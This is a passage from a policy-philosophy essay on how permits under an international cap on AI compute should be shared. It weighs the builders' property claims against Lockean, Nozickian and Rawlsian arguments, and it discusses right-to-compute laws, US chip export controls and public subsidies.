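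Access to models comes closer to what most people need than a share of compute does. But in January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least 20% of average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less there, but users elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. People who only have access to a model also leave the important choices to its developer, including which languages the model handles well.

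Money is the most flexible form, since recipients can spend it on AI or on something they need more. Under a cap, however, the supply of compute could not grow to meet demand, and a state with plenty of money might find that no owner would sell to it. Dennis and colleagues had no reason to consider this problem. A permit would give the state some bargaining power, because chip owners would need permits.

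A treaty could combine the two. Caney mentions a proposal by the philosopher Henry Shue to make some emission rights inalienable, so that governments could not sell what their people depend on. Each state could similarly keep a small reserve of compute for hospitals, schools and research, run it in monitored datacenters, and sell its other permits.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed another mixture on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. Under "universal basic compute", everyone would receive a slice of the compute that runs a future model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research. The slice would go to people rather than governments, but a company would presumably still run the model and decide what it may do. The citizen's dividend in Plan A is closer to money than to compute.

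Universal basic compute would also cost far more than equal permits. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, permit included, each person's 43 hours a year on an H100e would be worth about $86, of which the permit accounts for only $5. The other $81 pays for chips, buildings and electricity, which an equal claim to permits does not cover.

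## Do those who built the fabs and datacenters deserve the capped compute?

The companies that paid for the chips and datacenters could argue that they should get the permits too. They might say that their work made the compute theirs, that they have earned a reward, or that they bought everything lawfully. Each of these claims rests on a different theory of property, though people often treat them as one.

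### Labour, desert and entitlement

In section 27 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that whoever removes something from its natural state has "mixed his labour with" it and so owns it, at least where "enough, and as good" remains for others. In section 28 he extends this to "the turfs my servant has cut", so an employer can own what employees produce. Without that extension, his theory would imply that most AI chips belong to technicians at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them.

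Locke was explaining how people come to own things that nobody owned before. A chip factory uses very few unowned things, since the silicon, the machines and the land all had owners and prices. Those purchases explain who owns the chips better than labour does. The safe capacity for AI is unowned, but running a datacenter does not obviously mix labour with it. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has merely wasted the juice. Similarly, a company that runs a million chips has spent its money on the chips, and it needs some further reason to own part of the safe capacity for running them.

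Locke's reason for protecting labour also supports small holdings better than large ones. It fits a farmer's claim to a field much more easily than Microsoft's claim to its millionth chip. Hickey follows Gopal Sreenivasan in reading Locke as treating ownership of what we make as a way of fulfilling a more basic right to the means of self-preservation. Locke also held that people with no other way to survive have a right to part of others' surplus.

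A desert claim concerns what people have done. In *Justice and Personal Desert* (1963), Joel Feinberg argued that anyone who deserves something must deserve it because of some fact about them. The builders could cite contribution, effort or risk, but different people supplied each. Engineers designed the chips, construction crews worked hard, and shareholders and lenders bore the financial risk. None of these corresponds to the number of chips a company holds. A firm that bought 10,000 chips in 2016, when few investors expected much of AI, arguably took a greater risk than one that bought 100,000 in 2026.

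Many of the builders have also already been rewarded. Nvidia sold its chips at a large profit, and a treaty that makes those chips scarce does not give it a new claim to be rewarded for the same work. Deserving a reward also doesn't settle what form the reward should take. A company could deserve a great deal of money for building datacenters without deserving 72% of the world's compute.

Nozick's own theory, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), does not rely on desert. A holding is just if its owner justly acquired it when it was unowned or received it through a just transfer from someone entitled to it. The theory also requires that past injustices be rectified. In Nozick's best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Chamberlain is entitled to the money whether or not anyone thinks he deserves it. This theory gives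 the builders their strongest argument, because Amazon would have to show only that it and its suppliers acquired everything through permitted steps, not that it worked harder or contributed more than anyone else.

### From owning chips to running them

With Nozick's theory behind it, the builders' argument runs as follows:

1. The builders made the chips, or bought them from those who did, with money that was theirs.
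2. Whoever acquires a thing by such steps owns it.
3. Owning a machine includes the right to run it.
4. A permit under the cap is permission to run a machine.
5. Therefore the permits belong to the owners of the machines.

Owning a machine includes the right to run it only within limits, and this is the weak point in the builders' claim. Even Nozick, who gave owners more freedom than most philosophers would, wrote that his property rights in his knife let him leave it where he liked, but not in someone else's chest. The owner of a fast car may not drive it through a town at 200 kilometres an hour. After an explosion at Alfred Nobel's nitroglycerine works in Stockholm killed several people in 1864, including his brother, the authorities banned such work within the city, and Nobel moved it to a barge on a lake. He kept his explosives and the rights to his inventions, and lost only the freedom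 to use them where they endangered the neighbours.

The builders' argument therefore also has to assume that running their chips at the present scale does not expose other people to a risk they have a right to refuse. States that adopted a cap would have concluded that it does. Owners could still challenge that conclusion, particularly for chips doing harmless work, but proving that they bought the chips would not help their case.

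Wells are a closer analogy to compute than cars are, because the danger comes from the total that everyone pumps. In 1993 Texas created an authority to cap withdrawals from the Edwards Aquifer and issue permits based mainly on past use. Two farmers who had asked for 700 acre-feet of water a year received a permit for 14. In *Edwards Aquifer Authority v. Day* (2012), the Texas Supreme Court held that landowners own the water beneath their land, so a limit on pumping may entitle them to compensation. The ruling gives the builders only limited support, because the farmers' case rested on their ownership of the water. Owning a pump, the counterpart of a datacenter, would not have been enough.

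Builders can reply that a restriction which removes most of a thing's value amounts to taking it. In *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922), the United States Supreme Court ruled for a company that could no longer mine coal it owned beneath other people's houses, and Justice Holmes wrote that a regulation which "goes too far" counts as a taking. But seven years earlier, in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian*, the same court had let Los Angeles close a brickyard whose fumes bothered its neighbours, even though the owner said this cut the land's value from $800,000 to $60,000. Under American law, both the size of the loss and the harm the restriction prevents matter.

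How much owners would lose under a cap depends heavily on whether they could trade permits. In the worked case, equal division without trade would idle 94% of the compute in the United States, about as large a loss as the brickyard's. If permits traded at $1,000 a year per H100e, American owners could keep everything running for about $940 a year per unit. A unit rented out continuously at $2 an hour brings in $17,520 a year, so the permits would take roughly 5% of that income. Few people would call a 5% charge confiscation, though permits could cost much more.

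Even if the builders could show that a cap takes their property, they would normally be owed compensation rather than permits. Nozick held that when a society forbids an ordinary activity because it might harm others, as when it stops people with epilepsy from driving, it must compensate those people for the disadvantage this causes them. He did not extend this to people forbidden to play Russian roulette on others. Whether the builders would be owed anything on this view depends on whether frontier AI development is more like driving with epilepsy or playing Russian roulette on others.

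### Creating a resource

Builders might also claim permits on the ground that they created the resource the treaty divides. Kamminga (2020), in *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics*, defends a similar position for fossil fuels. He accepts that heavy emitters gain no claim merely by having emitted. Rudolf Schuessler had compared them to people sharing a cake, who don't earn a bigger slice by eating quickly, and Kamminga thinks this comparison defeats Bovens's appeal to past use. He wants to replace "emissions grandfathering" with "resources grandfathering", under which a country that creates fossil resources gains a claim to use them in future.

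Kamminga's case rests on the view that resources are largely products of a culture, with its science, laws and habits of enterprise, so it is a mistake to picture them lying about for the world to share. Coal and oil were in the ground for millions of years but did little for anyone until people learned to exploit them. He takes much of this history from the Catholic writer Michael Novak, who lists American breakthroughs such as igniting anthracite in 1809 and drilling an oil well in Pennsylvania in 1859. Kamminga adds an example from the philosopher David Miller, in which a poor country with uranium under its soil has nothing of much value until someone knows how to mine and use it.

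The atmosphere is harder to fit into this argument, because nobody invented it. Kamminga relies on the economist Olivier Godard, who argues that the air's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases became a resource only when industry had a use for it, and became scarce only late in the twentieth century. Godard calls the idea that humanity already owned this capacity in common in 1850 a "retrospective illusion". Kamminga concludes that Western countries may keep relatively high emission permits, because they created the industrial economy that made emitting worthwhile. On this view, China, India and Qatar get no such allowance, however much they have emitted, because they adopted methods that others had invented.

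In one respect, this argument fits compute better than it fits coal. A critic of Kamminga can say that Novak's inventors discovered uses for something nature had provided, but that criticism has almost no force against a chip like the H100, which people designed within the last few years. Most of the designers are also alive and easy to identify.

The fit is worse on the question of who holds the claim. Kamminga rewards creators and gives nothing to countries that merely adopt a technology, even if they pay for it. By the same reasoning, Oracle, which bought its AI chips from others, would have no claim as a creator. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits, would have strong claims. In the worked case, both belong to "everyone else", whose members together hold 18%. The United States would still do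 well, because American companies designed most of the chips. Quotas based on who created the compute would differ from quotas based on who holds it, and they would be much harder to calculate, especially because so much of the underlying knowledge is shared.

Another problem is that builders made the chips, not the safe capacity, which is the world's tolerance of AI activity. Following Godard, they could argue that they turned this tolerance into a resource, since nobody had any use for it until they developed frontier AI. But finding a use for something gives a weaker claim to it than making it does. The first factory to discharge dye into a river gives the river's capacity to dilute dye a value it did not have before. It would be odd to conclude that the factory may keep using most of that capacity once people downstream need the water.

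Even if creation gives rise to a claim, the claim need not last forever. Kamminga quotes Novak's praise for the patent laws that stimulated British invention. Those laws gave an inventor 14 years of exclusive use, after which anyone could copy the invention. If patents are the model, the creators of AI chips might have a claim to larger quotas for a limited period. Many of them already hold chip patents that customers have paid for.

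Kamminga does not think creation is enough on its own either. He adds a principle of no harm, because a right to use what one has created does not include a right to injure people elsewhere. He argues that the West's high emissions have done excessive harm to those who suffer most from climate change and did little to cause it, and that the West owes them a debt, provided that they avoid fossil fuels themselves. He considers the duty not to harm more basic than any duty to help. He also adds a principle of ability to pay, because power brings responsibility, so rich countries should help fund the energy transition and adaptation worldwide. Grandfathering is only his starting point, and it supports high permits in relative rather than absolute terms.

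The no-harm principle would have to play a larger role for compute than for emissions. Climate damage builds up over decades, and an emitter can pay for at least some of it afterwards, but nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed most of humanity. The principle would therefore have to limit how much compute anyone runs before having built the fabs and datacenters could justify a larger share of what remained. The ability-to-pay principle would suggest that present holders should fund inspections and help countries that have little compute, even if they kept most of the permits.

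### Desert under changing rules

In section 48 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls rejects the idea that a just society rewards people according to what they morally deserve. What the market pays for a contribution depends on supply and demand, and singers do not become less deserving when fewer people want to hear them. Rawls holds that if just rules offer a reward for doing something, the people who do it are entitled to the reward. But that entitlement exists only under those rules, so people can't appeal to it when deciding which rules to adopt.

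Companies that bought chips before the cap are entitled to those chips and to the profits they have already made, but their success under the old rules does not show how the new rules should distribute permits. Basketball teams were in a similar position in 1979, when the National Basketball Association introduced the three-point line and made long shots worth more than short ones. Teams that had won championships by scoring from close range kept their titles, but they were not entitled to keep short shots as valuable relative to long ones. Whether the companies relied on the old rules so heavily that a sudden change would wrong them is a separate question.

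Rawls's condition that the rules be just also casts some doubt on present holdings. American export controls kept Chinese companies from buying the best chips, so the 72% share partly reflects rules written by the leading holder's government. An American company can answer that every purchase it made was lawful. That may be enough for Nozick, but not for Rawls, who judges the rules as well as the purchases made under them.

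Nozick complained that theories like Rawls's treat goods as if they had fallen from the sky, though goods "come into the world already attached to people" who have claims on them. The objection is powerful for chips, because every chip has an owner from the moment it leaves the factory. Permits are different because nobody owns them until the parties to the treaty allocate them.

But Rawls wrote about the institutions of a single society and did not apply his principles of distribution to the whole world. Kamminga cites Rawls's later book *The Law of Peoples* to support his own view, because it attributes a people's wealth mainly to its political culture and industriousness. A defender of the builders could accept Rawls's account of desert within a society but deny that states owe one another anything similar. That position is harder to defend once states have created a common institution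 to issue a fixed number of permits, because someone must then justify its rules to all of them.

### The right to compute in American law

The ownership view became law in Montana in April 2025, when the governor signed a "right to compute" bill. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) finds that the state constitution's protections of property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use computational resources. Any restriction on owning or using them for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* identifies this as strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American courts. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) places the provision in a chapter on state actions that affect private property.

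The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means can't achieve. Its examples include fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from datacenters. The list doesn't mention catastrophic risk from AI, but it is open-ended, and a court would probably accept preventing such a risk as a compelling interest. The act also requires anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, though only after deployment. An earlier draft in the Montana Legislature would also have required deployers to be able to disable such a system.

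The act would not stop the United States from joining a compute treaty, because it binds only state and local government and disclaims any effect on federal law. A federal statute that made unpermitted computing illegal would also remove most of the right, since the act protects only lawful purposes.

Other states have taken up the idea, with less success. ALEC, a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, based its *Right to Compute Act* on Montana's law. The act leaves out the duty to write a risk policy, and ALEC advises states to place it alongside their rules on regulatory takings, the legal name for the builders' complaint about lost value. The table shows what happened to several state measures.

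| State | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | General right to own and use computing resources | In force since April 2025 |
| Arizona | Bars local regulation of lawful computing in a home | Signed in 2025 |
| New Hampshire | General right, close to Montana's wording | Passed the House in March 2026; the Senate sent it for further study in May |
| Ohio | Limits on state agencies and local governments | Approved in committee; not passed by the House as of August 2026 |
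| Idaho | Similar to Montana's | Failed in committee |

The entries come from summaries and records of the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2342*, the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*, except Idaho's, which comes from Gizmodo. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* exempts the legislature, so Ohio's lawmakers could still restrict computing by statute. News From The States reported that South Dakota's governor, by contrast, signed a law that stops the state from overriding local limits on datacenters.

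Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of new technology, argue that governments should regulate harmful conduct rather than computing capacity. They object even to compute thresholds that would have affected only the largest developers, as in a failed California bill. An aggregate cap is the kind of rule they oppose, and it would be hard to defend as narrowly tailored because it also restricts harmless computing. Its defenders would have to show that a ceiling on training runs is not enough, for example because inspectors can't tell harmless computing from dangerous computing until it is too late.

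These laws support existing owners less than their name suggests. A right to compute protects people who want to buy their first chip as fully as it protects Microsoft, and it gives nobody a share of a fixed total. If a treaty gave existing owners all the permits, a newcomer in Montana could buy a chip but would have no permit to run it.

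## Did early builders leave "enough, and as good" for others?

A newcomer with a chip but no permit could complain that earlier buyers had left nothing to take. Locke's condition that "enough, and as good" must remain for others gives this complaint some force. Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso and disagree about how much it requires.

### How much must an owner leave?

In the *Second Treatise*, Locke compares taking plentiful land to drinking from a river. Even a long drink injures nobody if a whole river of the same water remains. He also thought enclosing land could benefit others, because a farmer who gets as much from ten enclosed acres as from a hundred wild ones in effect gives ninety acres to mankind.

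Nozick saw a problem with reading the proviso strictly. Suppose Zoe arrives to find no land left. Yusuf, who claimed the last plot, left nothing for her, so he broke the proviso. But Xavier, who claimed the plot before that, left Yusuf with nothing he could rightfully take, so Xavier broke it too. By the same reasoning, so did every earlier settler, back to the first. Nozick therefore adopted a weaker version, under which taking something must not leave anyone worse off than if it had stayed unowned. Zoe then has no complaint if the farms provide wages and cheap bread that make up for her lack of land.

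Left-libertarians, who combine strong individual rights with equal claims to nature, think owners must leave much more. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Hillel Steiner argues that everyone has a claim to an equal share of the value of natural resources, so anyone who takes more owes the others compensation. Michael Otsuka, in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), would let people acquire unowned resources only if everyone else can acquire an equally advantageous share, which might need to be larger for someone with a disability. Under both versions, Microsoft could keep chips it paid for but would have a more limited claim to the safe capacity. If all the safe capacity counted as a natural resource, Steiner's version would require something like the $27.1 billion a year that American firms would pay under equal, tradable permits.

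Locke also had a rule against waste, which let people take only as much as they could use before it spoiled. If the grass in an enclosure rotted on the ground, anyone else could claim the land. Money loosened this limit, because an owner could sell the surplus for gold, which does not rot. For compute, the rule would count against a company that hoarded permits to keep them from its competitors, but not against one that rented out spare capacity. A treaty could apply the rule by cancelling any permit that its holder neither used nor sold within a year.

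### Bovens's argument for past users

Bovens begins with an unproductive stretch of common land. Settlers fence off large or small plots, depending on their needs and ambitions, and some people prefer to work for wages. Nobody takes more than they can use, and each new farm benefits some people and harms nobody. Eventually any new farm would harm someone, so the fencing stops. The existing farmers keep their plots, and newcomers have to buy land.

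Industry used the atmosphere in much the same way. England's first steam engine harmed no one in Tuvalu, and for a time industrial growth may have left no country worse off. Bovens argues that if people had noticed when the atmosphere's safe capacity ran out, they could have capped total emissions and let existing emitters continue at their current levels. Anyone who wanted to emit more would have had to buy the right from someone else.

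Nobody limited emissions in time, and they kept rising. Bovens compares this to fruit farmers who discover that their orchards depend on a water source too small to support them all. Few people would divide the water equally among all local residents, whether or not they farmed. Most would give some weight to investments made while there was still enough water. Orchards planted later would not get this protection, and Bovens similarly thinks that developed countries' later emissions oblige them to help poorer countries financially.

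Bovens also limits the claims of early users. If a boating lake became crowded in 1960, it would be reasonable to license the existing boats and admit no more. Reserving the atmosphere for existing emitters in the same way would have kept poor countries poor, and they have few alternatives to industrialising, whereas a person without a boat can find another hobby.

Bovens therefore holds that the proviso continues to apply after someone has acquired a thing, though less strictly. He uses Nozick's example of a desert where every well but one runs dry. If the owner of the remaining well was merely lucky, he may not charge whatever he likes for the water. If his well survived because he looked after it, his claim is stronger, but it weakens as the well passes to heirs who did none of the work. Bovens would also protect a minimum standard of living and take account of equality and efficiency.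 Under his approach, emission rights start out unequal and gradually converge.

Meyer and Sanklecha (2017) also defend grandfathering in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, but they argue that Bovens's Lockean justification fails and base their defence on luck instead.

### Buying chips before a cap

Without a cap, buying chips usually leaves enough for others, like drinking from Locke's river. When Amazon orders a million chips, it gives manufacturers money and a reason to build more factories. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nozick gave an even closer example, a researcher who invents a drug and refuses to sell it. Other people are no worse off than if the researcher had never made the drug, and they can still buy the ingredients and try to make their own.

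The comparison fails when chip factories can't meet demand. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Washington think tank IFP, finds shortages of all three main inputs: advanced wafers, high-speed memory and the packaging that joins them. Demand for TSMC's most advanced wafers was about three times what it could make, and memory makers had sold their entire output for 2026. Nvidia had reserved more than half of TSMC's expected packaging capacity for the year. IFP estimates that making 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips for China could delay about 75,000 newer B200s for American customers.

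These shortages mostly delay purchases, because manufacturers are building more capacity. But if a cap took effect before the queue cleared, a delay would become a permanent loss. A Kenyan firm that had ordered chips in 2026 for delivery in 2028 might receive them too late to count towards Kenya's holdings, while a larger customer that had jumped the queue would have its chips counted.

### Who leaves latecomers worse off?

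A cap makes compute scarce as soon as it takes effect. If American owners run 28.8 million H100e under a cap of 40 million, 11.2 million remain for everyone else, and new factories can't change that. The builders can fairly blame the treaty for this scarcity, because Microsoft's purchases in 2024 did not stop Kenya from buying chips, whereas a cap would.

If the proviso is violated now, that does not necessarily make earlier chip purchases unfair. Nozick's argument that a violation by the last settler invalidates every earlier claim depends on each settler keeping the land permanently. A chip uses up safe capacity only while it runs, and most of the chips bought in 2024 will be obsolete by the early 2030s. Latecomers can accept that every purchase was fair and still object to how many chips owners keep running under the cap.

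Under a cap, current holders of compute would resemble the owner of the last well, except that the law would have closed the other wells. Most would have their advantage because the treaty counted existing chips, not because of their own care. A company that had spent heavily on securing its datacenters might have a better claim, like an owner who kept his well from drying up.

Locke's discussion of English commons also supports the latecomers' claim. Villagers held this land in common by agreement, and nobody could fence off part of it without the others' consent, because what remained would not be as good for them as the whole. A cap would put the safe capacity under a similar agreement among states. On Locke's account, a state that wanted an unusually large part of it would need the others' consent and couldn't rely on its past use alone.

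Nozick's version is much easier for present holders to satisfy. If nobody controlled the safe capacity, anyone could use it, and the result might be a catastrophe. If a cap prevented that, almost any division of it would leave everyone better off, whether the United States received 72% or 4%. His version therefore gives negotiators little help in choosing between those shares.

Bovens's comparison between boats and industry is more useful because it focuses on what latecomers lose. If American companies sold AI services abroad at ordinary prices, a country with few chips would be like someone who has no boat but can take the ferry. If they restricted access or charged monopoly prices, the country would be closer to one that couldn't industrialise.

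### Choosing a cutoff date

Bovens protects only the use that took place before the proviso failed, which happened when use began to leave too little for others. People who went further without knowing this may not be to blame, but they still had no right to do so.

For compute, this test could favour current holders. If the world can safely run 40 million H100e, total use stayed within the safe level until about September 2026, and almost everything built before then would count as legitimate. But nobody knows the safe level, so negotiators would probably look for a public event to mark the cutoff instead.

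Developers' own warnings are one candidate. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for the century in 2011, when there were hardly any AI chips to protect. A later warning, signed by the heads of three leading companies, is easier to use. The table compares it with other events, using Epoch AI's sales figures up to the end of the nearest quarter. The January 2025 figure is based on the tripling of the stock in 2025. The sales figures begin in 2022 and leave out older chips, and the last column assumes the United States held 72% throughout.

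| Cutoff | Event | World stock (H100e) | Share of a 40 million cap | American holdings protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First American controls on AI chips | 0.2 million | 0.5% | 0.1 million |
| May 2023 | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a warning about extinction | 0.6 million | 1.6% | 0.5 million |
| November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, discuss AI risk at Bletchley Park | 1.0 million | 2.6% | 0.7 million |
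| January 2025 | United States publishes chip limits for most countries | 6.7 million | 17% | 4.8 million |
| September 2026 | World stock reaches the level of the cap | 40 million | 100% | 28.8 million |

Equal division by population would give the United States 1.7 million H100e. Each of the three earliest cutoffs would protect less than that, so a Lockean argument with a cutoff in 2023 would give American owners almost no reason to prefer grandfathering. When the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, a cutoff one year before the cap protects 30% of the stock that exists when the cap begins, two years 9%, and three years 3%. At that rate, any cutoff more than about two years and four months before the cap would protect less for the United States than equal division would give it.

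Builders might answer that the cutoff should fix each country's share of compute instead of its amount. The United States could then keep 72% of the cap even with a cutoff in 2023. Bovens's final proposal refers to relative emission rights, but his homesteading story doesn't support fixing shares when the total stock was still tiny. A settler who fenced seven of the first ten acres claimed in a valley would own those seven acres, not 70% of the valley.

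The opening of treaty talks is a more practical cutoff date, because companies couldn't secure larger quotas by building faster during the negotiations. If talks lasted a year and the stock of chips grew 3.3-fold, the chips added during that year would make up 70% of the total, and none would count toward quotas. Companies that guessed when talks would begin and bought early would still benefit.

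### Were others free to buy chips?

Homesteading is fair only if other people may claim land too, but buyers of AI chips have faced growing restrictions since October 2022. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment used to make them, so China could not easily build its own.

At first, Nvidia could still sell China the H800, which matched the H100's 8-bit speed but had slower connections to other chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then offered the H20, with about 15% of the H100's rated speed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 963,000 H20s in 2024, with the combined computing power of only 144,000 H100s. Further controls in 2025 paused official exports of the H20, and Huawei became China's leading source of AI compute,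 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rule's three tiers of countries.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
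| 1 | 18 close partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Poland and Switzerland | 49,901 H100e per country through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under American arms embargoes | Licences normally refused |

The limit for second-tier countries was not adjusted for population. Without the exceptions, India would have had one H100e for about every 29,000 people, compared with one for every 205 if the compute in the worked case were divided equally. CSIS describes the aim as keeping these countries at least a generation behind the frontier. Some people defended the limits by arguing that few of these countries were serious contenders anyway. CSIS replied that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from forbidding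 it to try.

The national limits never took effect. In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026.

Other restrictions changed repeatedly in 2026. A rule in January let Nvidia apply to sell the H200 to China, but the Federal Register text limited shipments of each product to half the volume sold for use in the United States. Sellers also had to show that the exports would not divert factory capacity from American users. IFP reports that Nvidia paused production of H200s for China while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. In May, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences wherever they operate (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). In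 July, BIS (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there access to advanced chips without a licence.

Chinese companies could still generally rent advanced chips in other countries until 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a datacenter that provides Chinese companies with more compute than about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American buyers. A qualifying American company can therefore build a datacenter in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need.

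These barriers make it hard to say the American share came from open homesteading, at least in relation to China. Other countries have weaker complaints. France and Japan could buy almost as many chips as they liked, but bought far fewer than the United States. Malawi faced few legal obstacles for most of the period, but had neither the money nor the electricity for large datacenters. Whether Malawi was free to acquire chips depends on whether freedom requires only permission or also the means to buy and run them.

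### The security case for the controls

The American government had reasons for the controls that Locke's settlers did not have for fencing land. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warns that foreign militaries could use advanced AI to design weapons, speed up battlefield decisions and run autonomous systems, and that governments could use it to track their citizens. It also warns that AI could help people without expert training build chemical or biological weapons. Wider limits were meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimates suggest this was a real problem. BIS (2026) gave a similar reason when it announced the November rule, saying that customers could get around the limits on buying chips by renting them abroad.

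If these fears are well founded, the United States may not have wronged China by refusing to sell. A gun dealer does not have to leave enough, and as good, for a customer who is planning an attack. But a good reason to keep someone out does not entitle those inside to everything that person might have taken. A town might be right to quarantine a family during a land rush, but the other settlers could not later say that the family had had its chance.

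The security case is also much stronger against North Korea than against Switzerland or Portugal, both of which were in the second tier. BIS also gives preserving American technological leadership as a reason for controls. A country that restricts sales to stay ahead is deliberately leaving others with less, or with something not as good.

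## How much do public money, location and shared knowledge weaken the builders' claim?

Besides keeping some foreign buyers away from AI chips, the American government paid for part of the research and some of the factories behind chip production. Other governments also funded research and factories. Chipmakers and datacenter owners benefit too from their location and from knowledge that other people produced. These facts make the compute look less like the builders' own achievement, but they support different people's claims to it. Public money supports a claim by taxpayers in a few countries, luck in location supports one by people born in less fortunate places, and shared knowledge might support one by everyone.

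### What governments paid

TSMC grew out of a government project. Taiwan set up the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973 to bring foreign technology to local industry. According to the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*, the American company RCA trained ITRI's first chip engineers, and Morris Chang headed ITRI before he founded TSMC. TechInsights, a chip analysis firm, puts TSMC's start-up capital at $48 million. A state fund supplied 48.3% and the Dutch company Philips 27.5%, and the government pressed Taiwanese companies to provide the rest. Two more rounds in 1988 brought the total to $282 million. TSMC leased its first factory from ITRI and used ITRI's technology. SemiWiki reports that Philips paid $58 million, which probably includes later rounds because it exceeds the entire start-up capital.

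The most advanced AI chips also depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints very fine circuits with light. Only ASML sells the machines. Schacht and McLoughlin (1998), in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, told the US Congress that American government laboratories created the technology in the late 1980s as part of a missile defence programme. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, traces it further back, to Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT, who presented his first results in 1986. The American laboratories took up his research two years later.

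The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, estimated that it spent $1 billion on advanced lithography between 1991 and 2005, though not all of that went to EUV. Private companies paid for much of the later work. After the Energy Department cut its funding, a group led by Intel committed $250 million to the government laboratories in 1997 and covered all their EUV costs. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion to ASML in exchange for shares.

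More recent public support has been much larger.

| | Public support | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| US CHIPS Act, 2022 | Nearly $53 billion for chip production and research | New factories, and sometimes shares or part of the profits |
| US stake in Intel, 2025 | $8.9 billion, from grants already awarded | 9.9% of the company |
| China's "Big Fund", 2014, 2019 and 2024 | About 687 billion yuan ($95 billion) over three rounds | Shares in chip companies |
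| Virginia's sales tax exemption for datacenters | $928 million in fiscal year 2023 | Commitments to invest and hire |

The CHIPS Act total comes from Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025). The Commerce Department oversees $50 billion of it, according to NIST's *CHIPS Manufacturing USA Program*. Intel itself announced the terms of the stake. The Virginia figure comes from *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission. The Chinese total is the sum of the capital in the three rounds.

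These sums are small compared with the cost of the chips. At about $31,000 for an H100 in 2025, the 40 million H100e of the worked case would cost about $1.25 trillion, though newer chips provide the same speed for less. The CHIPS Act and the Big Fund together come to about 12% of that. Much of their money went to companies that make no AI chips, and Intel makes few. The roughly $23 million that Taiwan's state fund put into TSMC at the start may have mattered more than the billions that came later, because few private investors were willing to take the risk.

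### What taxpayers got back

A subsidy supports a claim by the people who paid for it. In the late 1990s, the Intel-led group negotiated with the Japanese company Nikon over a licence to the laboratories' EUV technology. Some critics objected that a foreign competitor would get something American taxpayers had funded. The same objection would have applied equally to a licence for Kenya.

In the worked case, if American taxpayers took over the entire claim of American companies, the United States would still have 28.8 million H100e, and only the division inside the country would change. Taiwan might gain because its public money helped produce chips now in Virginia, but Malawi would get nothing because it paid for none of this.

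Many of the taxpayers have also had a return. Someone who lends a friend money for a van and is repaid with interest has no claim to the van. Taiwan's state fund received shares in TSMC and still held about 6% of the company in 2024. The US Energy Department kept the right to use the consortium's EUV technology for defence without paying royalties. To join the American research programme in 1999, ASML promised to build a large factory in the United States and to buy 55% of the components for its commercial EUV machines from American suppliers.

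The Intel stake has been profitable too. The government paid $20.47 a share, and by late November 2026 its holding was worth close to $25 billion, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). Whether Intel freely agreed to the deal is in dispute. Documents from a shareholder's lawsuit suggest that a government lawyer warned Intel that refusing "will have consequences", and that the board found the terms unattractive but approved them within days. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms. If the shareholder is right, Intel has a complaint against the government, and taxpayers got more than they could fairly demand.

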